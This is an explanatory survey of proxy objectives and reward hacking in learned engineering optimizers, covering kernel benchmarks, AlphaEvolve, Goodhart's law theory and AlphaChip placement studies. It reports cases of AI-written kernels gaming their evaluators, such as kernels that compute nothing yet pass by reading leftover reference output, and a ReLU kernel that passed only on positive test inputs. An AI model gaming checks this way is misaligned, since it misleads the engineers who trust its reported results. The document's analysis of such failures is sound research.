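# Proxy Objectives and Evaluator Exploits in Learned Engineering Optimization

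## What learned optimizers are told to improve, and what engineers want

Engineering optimization is the search for a design that does well on some measurable quantity while staying within limits on others. A chip designer wants a circuit that runs fast and draws little power, and an aerodynamicist wants a car body with low drag and enough room inside. Engineers have used computers for parts of this search for decades. Learned optimizers are newer programs that use machine learning to propose designs or predict how a design will perform. They now place components on chips, order the steps of compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions), shape physical parts and run cooling plants. They also write kernels, small programs that each run one computation on a graphics processor (GPU).

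The figure of merit is the quantity engineers ultimately care about. For a finished chip it is power, performance and area (PPA), and for a program it is often running time. Optimizers seldom work on it directly. Instead they improve a proxy objective, a stand-in that is easier to evaluate. The proxy gap is the difference between how good a design looks on the proxy and how good it is on the figure of merit.

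### The loop

In nearly all of these systems, the optimizer proposes a candidate design, an evaluator scores it, and the score guides the next proposal. The evaluator is a program, such as a simulator, a timer, a cost formula, or a test harness that runs a candidate and checks its output.

To use AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code, an engineer supplies a starting program with the changeable parts marked, and an evaluation function *h* that maps any candidate program to one or more numbers, where higher is better (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The system builds a prompt from an earlier program in its database and a few others included as inspiration, and a language model replies with an edit. The system applies the edit, runs *h* on the result, stores the new program with its score, and starts again. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully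 Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a later engineering use in which only the top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

The result therefore depends heavily on *h*. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) says that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness". The engineer can also describe the goal in ordinary language in the prompt, which may steer the model's suggestions, but this description is not used to select which candidates survive. A candidate is therefore not penalized for violating a requirement that *h* leaves out.

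KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, has an evaluator simple enough to follow from start to finish. Each task comes with a reference version written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, run the reference and the candidate on five random inputs and compare the outputs. They also time both over repeated trials. The reference serves as the baseline, the existing program against which they measure improvement, and the speedup is the baseline's running time divided by the candidate's, so that a kernel taking half the time has a speedup of 2. Their summary metric is

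$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p),$$

which is the share of *N* tasks on which the kernel is both correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline. Even here several substitutions are at work. Five inputs stand in for every input the kernel will ever meet, and PyTorch in one particular configuration stands in for whatever a practitioner would otherwise have run. The timing covers the kernel alone, while the engineer presumably cares about the larger program that will contain it.

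### Four kinds of optimizer

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to chip design. Its agent starts with an empty canvas and places one macro (a large block, such as a memory) at a time. The reward is zero until the last macro is in place, and then it is a negative weighted sum of estimated wire length and routing congestion. The agent stores what it learns in its parameters and carries it over to the next chip. *Kevin* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels.

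Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, alters some of the better ones, scores the offspring and builds the next generation from those that score highest. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as an evolutionary search in which a language model generates the mutations and the evaluator is the fitness function. The method doesn't need a formula for how the score depends on the design, so almost any program can be the evaluator.

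The third approach, gradient descent through a surrogate model, does need such a formula, and gets it by learning one. A surrogate model is a learned model that predicts the result of an expensive simulation or measurement. If the surrogate is a neural network, ordinary calculus gives the slope of its prediction with respect to each design parameter, and the optimizer can step downhill:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_k),$$

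where $x_k$ is the current design, $\hat f$ the predicted cost and $\eta$ the step size. Allen, Lopez-Guevara and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Design using Differentiable Learned Simulators*, used gradients of this kind to shape airfoils and tools that steer fluids.

The approach worked well in a more recent case. In *CANTO*, Leibovici, Kovachki and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate on simulated airflow around a simplified car body with six shape parameters. They then minimized predicted drag under two constraints, which are limits a solution must meet whatever its score. These were a minimum enclosed volume and a maximum lift. (Their solver used the same gradients as the plain step above, but refined the method to handle constraints.) When they ran the winning shapes through the conventional flow simulator, the surrogate's predictions were within 2.2% of the simulated values, and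 drag was 4.4% to 20.4% below the best designs in the dataset that met the same constraints. It probably helped that six parameters is a small space and that the search stayed within the parameter range the dataset covered, where a learned model has the most data to draw on. The check compared the surrogate only with a simulator, so it didn't test how well the simulator matches real airflow.

The last kind of learned optimizer is a language-model agent that writes code, runs it, reads the errors and timings, and revises the code. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* describes a system that Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) built at the company Sakana AI. Each round begins by showing a group of language models up to five earlier correct kernels, sorted from slowest to fastest. The models write eight new ones. Further language-model calls screen these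 for likely faults, four go to a GPU for testing and timing, and the results are added to the archive. This system and AlphaEvolve are also forms of evolutionary search, so the categories overlap. The important difference is that a program can do anything its machine permits, which may include reading the memory that the evaluator uses or making its timer give wrong readings, while a placement agent can only put a block on a free grid cell.

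An optimizer of any of these kinds can benefit from a weakness in the score without noticing it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that preferentially keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate the search on the evaluator's mistakes. Reward hacking, the usual term for raising a score in ways its designer did not intend, therefore describes an outcome without implying a motive.

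### Why engineers use proxies at all

The most common reason for using a proxy is that the real objective takes too long to evaluate. Mirhoseini and colleagues report that commercial chip design tools take many hours, sometimes more than a day, to evaluate a single placement, while a reinforcement learner needs hundreds of thousands of examples. At ten hours each, 100,000 evaluations run one after another would take about 114 years. They wanted a reward they could compute in a few milliseconds, so they used wire length, which is quick to estimate and which they expected to correlate with power and timing.

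A closely related reason for using a proxy is time. Before an airflow simulation of a car can start, someone has to divide the space around the car into a mesh, often of ten million to a hundred million cells, and Leibovici and colleagues describe hours of manual cleaning and repair for industrial shapes. A surrogate can cut an evaluation from days to milliseconds. The more evaluations an optimizer needs, the faster the proxy has to be. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples, so its users can spend around 100 compute-hours on each candidate. For one kernel used to train Google's Gemini models, Novikov and colleagues skipped simulation and timed every candidate on the real chips.

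Direct measurement can also be noisy. Running times vary from one trial to the next, and an optimizer that picks the best of many candidates will tend to pick lucky timings along with good designs. *AMDKernelVault* (2026), which trains language models to write kernels for AMD processors, limits the damage by capping the reward for speed. For a speedup *s* of at least 1 the reward is

$$r^{\text{perf}} = \min\left(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\; 1.5\right).$$

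A kernel twice as fast as the baseline scores 0.375, and one four times as fast scores the maximum of 1.5. An erroneous reading of forty times also scores 1.5. The engineer wants a kernel that is truly forty times faster, so the cap deliberately departs from the figure of merit for the sake of stability.

Some measurements would be dangerous, such as letting an untrained controller learn the limits of a cooling plant by overheating it. Novikov and colleagues also avoided live measurements while searching for a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers, though they do not give danger as their reason. They scored candidate rules in a simulator fed with historical snapshots, tested the winner on recent workloads that were not used in the search, and only then put it on live machines.

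Engineers also have aims that nobody can measure completely. A kernel should be correct on all inputs, but a test suite checks only some of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes this as compression of a rich objective into a restricted signal. It cautions that compression does not have to lead to hacking, because a single score can rank designs well for a particular task. Using a proxy is not a mistake in itself. Mirhoseini and colleagues asked only that theirs correlate positively with the true reward. Such a correlation may not hold once an optimizer searches hard for high scores, which is the worry behind Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

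### Three faults that people run together

When a design scores well and then disappoints, the cause may be any of three quite different things.

A proxy gap occurs when a score correctly measures the wrong quantity. *Benchmarking End-to-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared seven placers on a processor design named ariane133. The wire lengths were calculated correctly, but the placer with the shortest estimated wiring between macros also had the worst timing.

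A fault in the evaluator may also let a candidate score well without doing the task, which is called an evaluator exploit. *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's revision of the KernelBench benchmark, lists kernels that compute nothing but pass the correctness check because the evaluator reads their output from memory that still holds the reference answer.

The third possibility is a measurement fault, where the objective is right and the candidate doesn't exploit the evaluator, but the score is misleading. The same laboratory found dozens of KernelBench tasks that finished in microseconds, so the fixed delay of launching a kernel could hide the difference between a good kernel and a poor one. A weak baseline also makes scores misleading. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard comparison left off a one-line PyTorch setting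 that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern NVIDIA GPUs, so a kernel that only turned it on appeared to be an improvement.

These failures need different repairs and leave results of different value. The ariane133 layout is still valid, and an engineer who cared more about power than timing might prefer it. A kernel timed against a weak baseline still computes the right answer, and timing it against a stronger one will show its actual speedup, if any. The kernel that computes nothing is useless, and the evaluator needs patching before anyone trusts its other scores.

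Some cases are hard to class as either a proxy gap or an evaluator exploit. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the shape used in testing. All the test inputs were positive, so the kernel passed, with a 374-fold speedup. This is better classed as an evaluator exploit, because the kernel gives wrong answers on ordinary inputs and so does not do the task. It could also be called a proxy gap, since the evaluator compared the outputs accurately and the tests only omitted negative numbers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* puts omitted requirements and wrongly assessed ones under one heading, proxy error.

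### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can derive from theory the conditions under which a harder search widens the proxy gap, but not whether a particular tool meets them. In a correlation study, they evaluate many designs on both the proxy and the figure of merit to see whether the two track each other, as Wang and colleagues did with 20 circuits. However, a correlation across ordinary designs may not hold among the extreme ones that an optimizer finds.

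Case reports show that a failure can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that raised their score by returning a value of a type the evaluation function did not expect. An audit goes further by showing that a particular result was false. Lange and colleagues audited their own results on KernelBench and found that their system's average speedup fell from 3.13 to 1.49 when they excluded tasks with exploitable flaws. (*Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) lists their paper as the revised version of Sakana AI's "AI CUDA Engineer" of February 2025.) An audit does not explain why the false result arose or show whether unchecked results are correct.

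When Zhang and colleagues re-measured with the faster baseline and a wider set of test inputs, GPT-5.5's average speedup dropped from 1.43 to 0.88, so the apparent gain was actually a slowdown. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) instead inserts kernels into the training loops of real neural networks to measure how much of the speedup found in isolation remains.

To learn what causes gaming, researchers need experiments that change one condition and hold the others fixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives coding agents one set of tests to work against and keeps a second, held-out set that they never see while searching. It measures reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Researchers can then change the model or the search strategy and see how the difference changes. The paper's comparison of short and long tasks gives weaker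 evidence about cause, because long tasks differ from short ones in more than length.

Only deployed systems provide direct evidence about the figure of merit under working conditions. After Google adopted AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule, measurements across its data centers agreed with the simulator and showed that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources, which would otherwise sit idle. This result validates only one proxy in one place. Because companies choose which deployments to write about, published successes are poor evidence of how often other deployments work.

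## Theory: why searching harder can widen the gap

The simplest model of an optimizer draws *n* candidate designs at random, scores each one and keeps the highest scorer. Real optimizers use more sophisticated search methods, but this model simplifies the arithmetic and lets *n* represent search effort.

### The best of *n* candidates

Write a candidate's score as

$$S = V + E,$$

where $V$ is its true value on the figure of merit and $E$ is the evaluator's error. Suppose that both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and that they are independent, so that a bad design is as likely as a good one to get a generous score.

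The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, so the winner of 100 candidates scores about √2 × 2.51 = 3.55. Since $V$ and $E$ vary equally, they contribute equally, on average, to any given score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid S = s] = s/2.$$

The winner's true value is therefore about 1.77, and the other 1.77 of its score is error. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.45 and has a true value of about 2.72.

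Searching harder has increased the overstatement from 1.77 to 2.72, but it has also raised the true value by 0.95. An engineer who expected 5.45 will get less than that, but will still have a better design than one who stopped at 100.

*Photons = Tokens* (2026) sets out the general rule that the fraction of the winner's score that reflects true value is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. Here ρ² is one half. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, ρ² would be one fifth, and the winner of 100 candidates would score 5.61 but have a true value of 1.12. A noisier evaluator therefore gives the winner a higher score while selecting a worse design.

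Decision analysts call this overstatement the optimizer's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased. If ten alternatives are all worth zero and their estimates are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that doesn't need normal distributions. The chosen alternative has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best one, and a true value no higher. Its overstatement is therefore at least as large as the truly best alternative's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

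The optimizer's curse weakens as the alternatives' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper puts the average overstatement at 0.54 for three alternatives worth −1, 0 and 1, but at only 0.07 for values of −3, 0 and 3. The late stages of a search are therefore more vulnerable, because the candidates are often small variations on one good design and most of the difference between their scores may be error. Errors that all candidates share do less harm. A simulator that underestimates every design's drag by the same amount still ranks the designs correctly.

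Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior expectation, which in the example above means halving every score. Halving every score corrects the forecast without changing which candidate wins. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, likewise describes the curse as an over-optimistic estimate, not necessarily a bad choice.

### Heavy-tailed errors and evaluator exploits

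True value keeps rising in this model because normal distributions have thin tails. An independent true value and error of 5 each are far more likely than one of 10 and the other of 0, so about half of a score of 10 probably comes from true value. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true values are not, a score of 10 most likely comes from one huge error on an ordinary design.

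Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied designs that score above a threshold $t$ as $t$ rises without limit. Suppose the errors are independent of true value. If they have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value, the expected true value of the selected designs falls back to the average of all candidates. If the errors have thin enough tails and true value has no upper bound, expected true value instead rises without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that score and true value are even negatively correlated among the top scorers when the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than that of true value.

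Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for straying from the starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' behavior. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. Shifting a probability of one in a thousand to outcomes scored 1,000 too high raises the average score by about 1. Shifting one in a million to outcomes scored 1,000,000 too high raises it by about the same amount, with a smaller penalty. The penalty approaches zero as the errors get larger and rarer, so a model can earn a high average score while behaving almost exactly as it did before training.

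An evaluator exploit acts like one of these errors. The hardware limits how fast a kernel can do the required work, but not the apparent speed of a kernel that skips it, such as the ReLU kernel with its 374-fold speedup. The evaluator's error is small for most candidates but very large for a few.

Suppose that one in a thousand candidates in the earlier model is an exploit that scores 10 but is worth 0, and that the rest are unchanged.

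| Candidates (*n*) | Chance of at least one exploit | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 2.25 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 10% | 4.16 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.01 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 10.00 | 0.00 |

The score rises throughout the table, while true value peaks at around 130 candidates and then collapses. Errors that never exceed 10 are not strictly heavy-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues treat bounded errors as effectively heavy-tailed when they get large enough. An exploit only has to beat the best score the search would find without one.

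A bounded score, like the capped reward in *AMDKernelVault*, only partly protects against exploits. Under that cap, an exploit with a huge apparent speedup still gets the same score as a legitimate kernel that is four times as fast as the baseline, and a higher score than any slower legitimate kernel. Kwa and colleagues also warn that bounding can discard information when the true quantity itself takes extreme values, as financial returns do.

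A good correlation between proxy and true value on ordinary designs doesn't give much protection either. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two are common, with true values of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy scores of 0.62 and 0.48. The third occurs 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4 and a proxy score of 0.64. The correlation across ordinary outputs is about 0.88, yet an optimizer that maximizes the proxy picks the third output, which has the lowest true value.

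The gap can also widen when the errors don't have heavy tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the search as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answers and the highest-scoring incorrect ones. Suppose there are equally many correct and incorrect kernels, and both groups have normally distributed scores. The correct kernels have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the incorrect ones have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Correct kernels outnumber incorrect ones above a score of 1, but the numbers are equal above 2, and above 4 there are about 17 incorrect kernels for every correct one.

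It also matters whether the error is independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues describe errors that are normal and unbiased but occur only on mediocre designs, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from these designs, and the winner's expected true value settles at no more than 1 however hard the search. They suspect that such dependence explains why experiments have found that true performance falls under optimization, even though the reward models they examined seemed to have thin tails.

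If true value rises and then falls, an engineer would like to stop at the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) also allows for steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. *Whether or Where?* (2026) gives a condition under which stopping works, which is that average true value, plotted against the candidates' rank by score, has a single peak. The winner's true value then also has a single peak as *n* grows, so once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one will help. Finding the peak still requires some measurements of true value, which are expensive. Pooling easy tasks with hard ones can also produce several peaks.

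### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that people have since called Goodhart's law.

Regressional Goodhart is the best-of-*n* result, in which selecting for a high score also selects for error. This happens, for example, when picking the fastest of many noisy kernel timings. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

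In extremal Goodhart, the search reaches designs for which the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. For example, a surrogate model trained on the drag of conventional car bodies may have to predict drag for a shape unlike any of them. The physics or the instrument's behavior may also change, as when a wind gauge reads low above its design speed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes the extremal kind as harder to anticipate because the change is sharp.

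Causal Goodhart comes from intervening on a system instead of selecting among existing cases. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind farm planned using measured wind speeds, which the turbines will alter. In kernel optimization, processor activity correlates with speed because well-written kernels tend to keep the processor busy. But an optimizer rewarded for activity can add pointless work, which raises activity and slows the program.

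Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with goals of its own. For example, a chip supplier who knows that a customer ranks chips by a benchmark can tune the chip to that benchmark at the expense of the customer's real workload. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* left this mechanism out because the models in its experiments were too weak for it, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. In a kernel benchmark, the same faulty kernel can be an extremal case if blind selection finds it by chance, or closer to an adversarial one if a language model has worked out how the evaluator operates and targets a weakness.

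### When no proxy can go wrong

An engineer might hope to avoid all this with a proxy that never ranks two options in the wrong order. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when such a proxy exists. Their setting is reinforcement learning, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions and $J(\pi)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. Two reward functions are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

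$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, they are unhackable.

One of their examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable because it never prefers a result that is worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks a clean attic (worth 1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen (together worth 2).

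Their main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open region, meaning a policy together with all the small adjustments to it. On such a set, two unhackable reward functions must rank all policies identically, unless one of them is trivial and rates every policy the same. This is because expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state, so the direction that increases a given reward is the same everywhere. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. The theorem also applies to the set of nearly optimal policies, because that set contains an open region too.

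For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues proved that a nontrivial unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a technical condition in that theorem and extends the theory to learned models of how an environment responds to actions. The impossibility result also holds for these models, but the guarantee for finite sets does not. Many engineering problems, such as placing blocks on a grid, are finite, but the theorem guarantees only that some proxy exists. That proxy may differ from the true objective only by ranking two policies as equal, and it may be no faster to compute.

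Unhackability is also a much stronger requirement than engineers usually need. In the first best-of-*n* example, the proxy ranks many pairs of candidates in the wrong order, so a definition of this kind counts it as hackable, even though searching harder improved the winner. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that hackability doesn't determine whether the resulting policy is beneficial or harmful. Under a looser definition by Laidlaw and others, restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy is hackable if optimizing it fully gives a worse true result than the reference policy did. This is close to the engineer's question of whether the new design is worse than the baseline.

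### Effort moves to what the evaluator covers

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts a 1991 economic model by Holmström and Milgrom, in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In the adapted model, an agent divides limited effort among *N* dimensions of output quality, of which the evaluator covers only *K*. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the evaluator's score, rather than the designer's real objective, drives the agent's behavior. Wang and Huang prove that for any λ above 0, the agent puts too little effort into the uncovered dimensions, so the overall result falls short of the best attainable.

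The loss in total quality can be small. In an example where speed and accuracy matter equally, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator rewards only speed and gives it the same weight the designer would. At λ = 0.5, the agent spends 80% of its effort on speed instead of 50%, and total quality is 5% below the best attainable. At λ = 0.9, it spends 99% on speed, and the loss is 23%.

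Wang and Huang's proof assumes that the evaluator measures some dimensions separately and does not measure the others at all, so they go too far in saying that their result holds for any evaluation architecture. They count a single overall score as covering just one dimension, but if that score equaled the designer's own weighted total, an agent maximizing it would divide its effort perfectly.

Wang and Huang's result about tools is more useful for code-writing agents. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If all pairs interact, 10 tools give at least 55 dimensions and 20 tools at least 210. An evaluator that covers five dimensions per tool could then cover 91% of them with 10 tools but only 48% with 20. Wang and Huang also conjecture, with only a partial proof, that sufficiently capable agents will start trying to make their output harder to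 evaluate.

*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) gives an example of an uncovered dimension. A kernel for attention, a core operation in language models, can carry out one step in 16-bit arithmetic where the reference uses 32-bit. It passes casual spot checks but exceeds the permitted error on large inputs. Veit proposes specifying exactly what each kernel must compute and confirming that the accompanying test rejects a faulty version that passes the basic checks. In Wang and Huang's terms, this raises *K*.

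### What the theorems leave open

An engineer applying this theory to a real placement tool or kernel benchmark would need to know how large the evaluator's errors get among extreme designs and whether they depend on true value. Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails of two language reward models, which are learned evaluators of text. They scored 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 written by a language model, and also ran a directed search for high-scoring text. The results were mostly consistent with thin tails. But if one output in a million triggers a fault, a sample of 16,000 has only a 1.6% chance of including such an output. An evolutionary or gradient-based optimizer might find the fault much sooner than random sampling, because it builds on partial successes. Simulators and timers may also have quite different errors from reward models.

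The exploit rate in the table above, one in a thousand, was also an assumption. If the rate were one in a million, a search over 10,000 candidates would end in an exploit only about 1% of the time. No theorem gives the rate for a particular evaluator, so someone has to examine the designs that score highest on it.

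## Chip placement: wirelength, density and congestion against the finished chip

A chip reaches the layout stage as a netlist, which lists its components and its nets. Each net is a group of pins that must be wired together. Most components are standard cells, tiny logic gates that often number in the hundreds of thousands. The netlist also includes a few dozen to a few hundred macros, which are much larger, and all the other components have to fit around them.

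After macro placement, a series of tools completes the layout. Cell placement puts the standard cells in the remaining space. Clock tree synthesis builds the network that carries the clock signal to every part of the chip. Global routing plans roughly which regions each wire will cross, and detailed routing gives every wire an exact path. Engineers can measure the finished design's power and timing only after these steps. *PPAPlace* (Chen and Han, 2026) reports that the steps took an average of 3.7 hours per layout on ten open-source circuits of modest size.

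### Wirelength, congestion and slack

The most common proxy is half-perimeter wirelength (HPWL). For each net *e*, it takes the smallest rectangle that encloses the net's pins and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

$$\text{HPWL} = \sum_{e}\left[\left(\max_{i\in e} x_i - \min_{i\in e} x_i\right) + \left(\max_{i\in e} y_i - \min_{i\in e} y_i\right)\right].$$

A net with pins at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 6) has a bounding rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so its estimated wirelength is 3 + 5 = 8. That is also the shortest possible wiring if wires run only horizontally and vertically. A fourth pin at (3, 4) lies inside the rectangle, so the estimate stays at 8, but the wiring must now be at least 9 long. Some optimizers use macro wirelength, a version that takes even less computation because it ignores the standard cells, and that is available as soon as the macros are in place.

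Two other proxies describe crowding. Density is how tightly components fill each region of the chip, and congestion is how much of each region's wiring space the nets will need. Where congestion is too high, wires have to take detours or the router fails.

Timing is part of the figure of merit. A signal has to arrive before the clock's next tick, and slack is the time it has to spare. If the clock ticks every 1.3 nanoseconds and a signal needs 1.4, its slack is −0.1 nanoseconds. Worst negative slack is the slack of the slowest path, which limits how fast the chip can run. Total negative slack is the sum of all the negative slacks. A design with slacks of −0.1, −0.05 and +0.2 has a worst negative slack of −0.1 and a total negative slack of −0.15.

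### AlphaChip's cost function

AlphaChip is Google's name for the reinforcement-learning placer that Mirhoseini and colleagues introduced in 2020 and published in *Nature* in 2021. Once its agent has placed the last macro, a simple physical simulation spreads clusters of standard cells around the macros, and the evaluator computes

$$C = W + \lambda D + \gamma G,$$

where *W* is normalized wirelength, *D* is density and *G* is congestion. The agent's reward is −*C*, so timing and power can improve only as a by-product of improving these three terms.

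Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, tested whether they do, with λ = γ = 0.5. They first ran the study in 2023, then repeated and enlarged it in a version that a journal accepted in December 2025. They put layouts from several sources through a commercial design flow, up to and including detailed routing. One of their circuits was BlackParrot, a four-core processor, here in a 45-nanometre manufacturing process with a target clock period of 1.3 nanoseconds:

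| Source of layout | Proxy cost | Routed wire (m) | Power (W) | Worst slack (ps) | Total slack (ns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4.51 | −230 | −3,013 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4.57 | −230 | −1,487 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4.43 | −144 | −356 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4.82 | −205 | −1,203 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4.49 | −191 | −868 |
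| Human expert | 1.263 | 25.9 | 4.47 | −97 | −322 |

(Simulated annealing makes random changes and becomes steadily less willing to accept bad ones. RePlAce is an academic placer that treats components as electric charges that push each other apart.)

The layout with the best proxy cost has the worst total slack, and the one with the worst proxy cost has the best total slack. Based on worst slack, the human layout could run at about 716 MHz and the annealed layout at about 654 MHz.

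The cost components help explain this result. The annealed and human layouts have the same estimated wirelength, 0.054, so they differ in cost only because of density and congestion. But the router completed both layouts without breaking any design rules. Once a layout can be routed, reducing congestion further may do little to improve the chip, yet the cost function keeps rewarding it at the same rate.

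BlackParrot at 45 nanometres is an extreme case. In a 7-nanometre version of the same circuit, the annealed layout again had the lowest cost, and its total slack was the third best of six. Across the study's nine combinations of circuit and process, though, the lowest-cost layout never had the best total slack. The human layouts had the highest cost in seven of the nine and the best or joint-best total slack in six. Human designers can consider timing directly, so these results reflect differences in method as well as the quality of the proxy. Simulated annealing and AlphaChip, however, minimize the same cost. Annealing reached a lower cost than pre-trained AlphaChip in six of the nine combinations and shorter routed wires in seven, but AlphaChip had the better total slack in more than half.

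### How well the cost tracks the final metrics

To test the proxy separately from the placement method, Cheng and colleagues also compared layouts that all came from AlphaChip. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of layout pairs that the proxy ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and random ranking would average 0. Both studies used Ariane, a processor with 133 macros.

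| Final metric | 2023 study: 15 layouts, 45 nm | Updated study: 30 layouts, 7 nm | Pairs ranked correctly in the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed wirelength | 0.26 | 0.40 | 70% |
| Power | 0.05 | 0.32 | 66% |
| Worst slack | 0.20 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Total slack | 0.05 | 0.09 | 54% |
| Cell area | −0.01 | 0.06 | 53% |

With only 15 layouts, chance alone gives correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.19, so none of the 2023 figures is clearly different from zero. With 30 layouts, the standard deviation is about 0.13, so the updated figures for wirelength and power are probably real, but those for timing could easily be due to chance.

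Cheng and colleagues conclude that optimizing this cost is not a sound design strategy. Their correlations support a narrower claim, that the cost predicts wirelength and power moderately well and timing very poorly, at least among AlphaChip's better layouts of one circuit.

### Google's reply

In *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to the 2023 study, AlphaChip's creators Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) point out that the study's correlations were weak but positive for every final metric except cell area, which AlphaChip treats as a constraint and does not try to improve. They add that weak proxies are normal in machine learning. Language models, for example, are trained to predict the next word, which is a very noisy signal of what their developers want.

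A weak correlation can be useful. If proxy cost and the final metrics were normally distributed and had the rank correlations reported in the updated study, choosing the lowest-cost layout out of 100 would improve routed wirelength by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.5 for a perfect proxy. The same choice would improve total slack by only about 0.35 standard deviations, and that assumes the correlation holds among the most extreme layouts.

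Goldie and colleagues also object that the 2023 study included only layouts with a cost below 0.9, which left out most of the results in its own main comparison. This is a serious objection, because restricting the range of a variable weakens its correlations. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, an ordinary correlation of *r* shrinks to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}},$$

where *u* is the spread of costs in the sample as a fraction of the full spread. A correlation of 0.8 across all layouts becomes 0.32 if the sample covers a quarter of the full spread. The cost could therefore be good at telling terrible layouts from decent ones, which matters early in training, and still look poor in the study.

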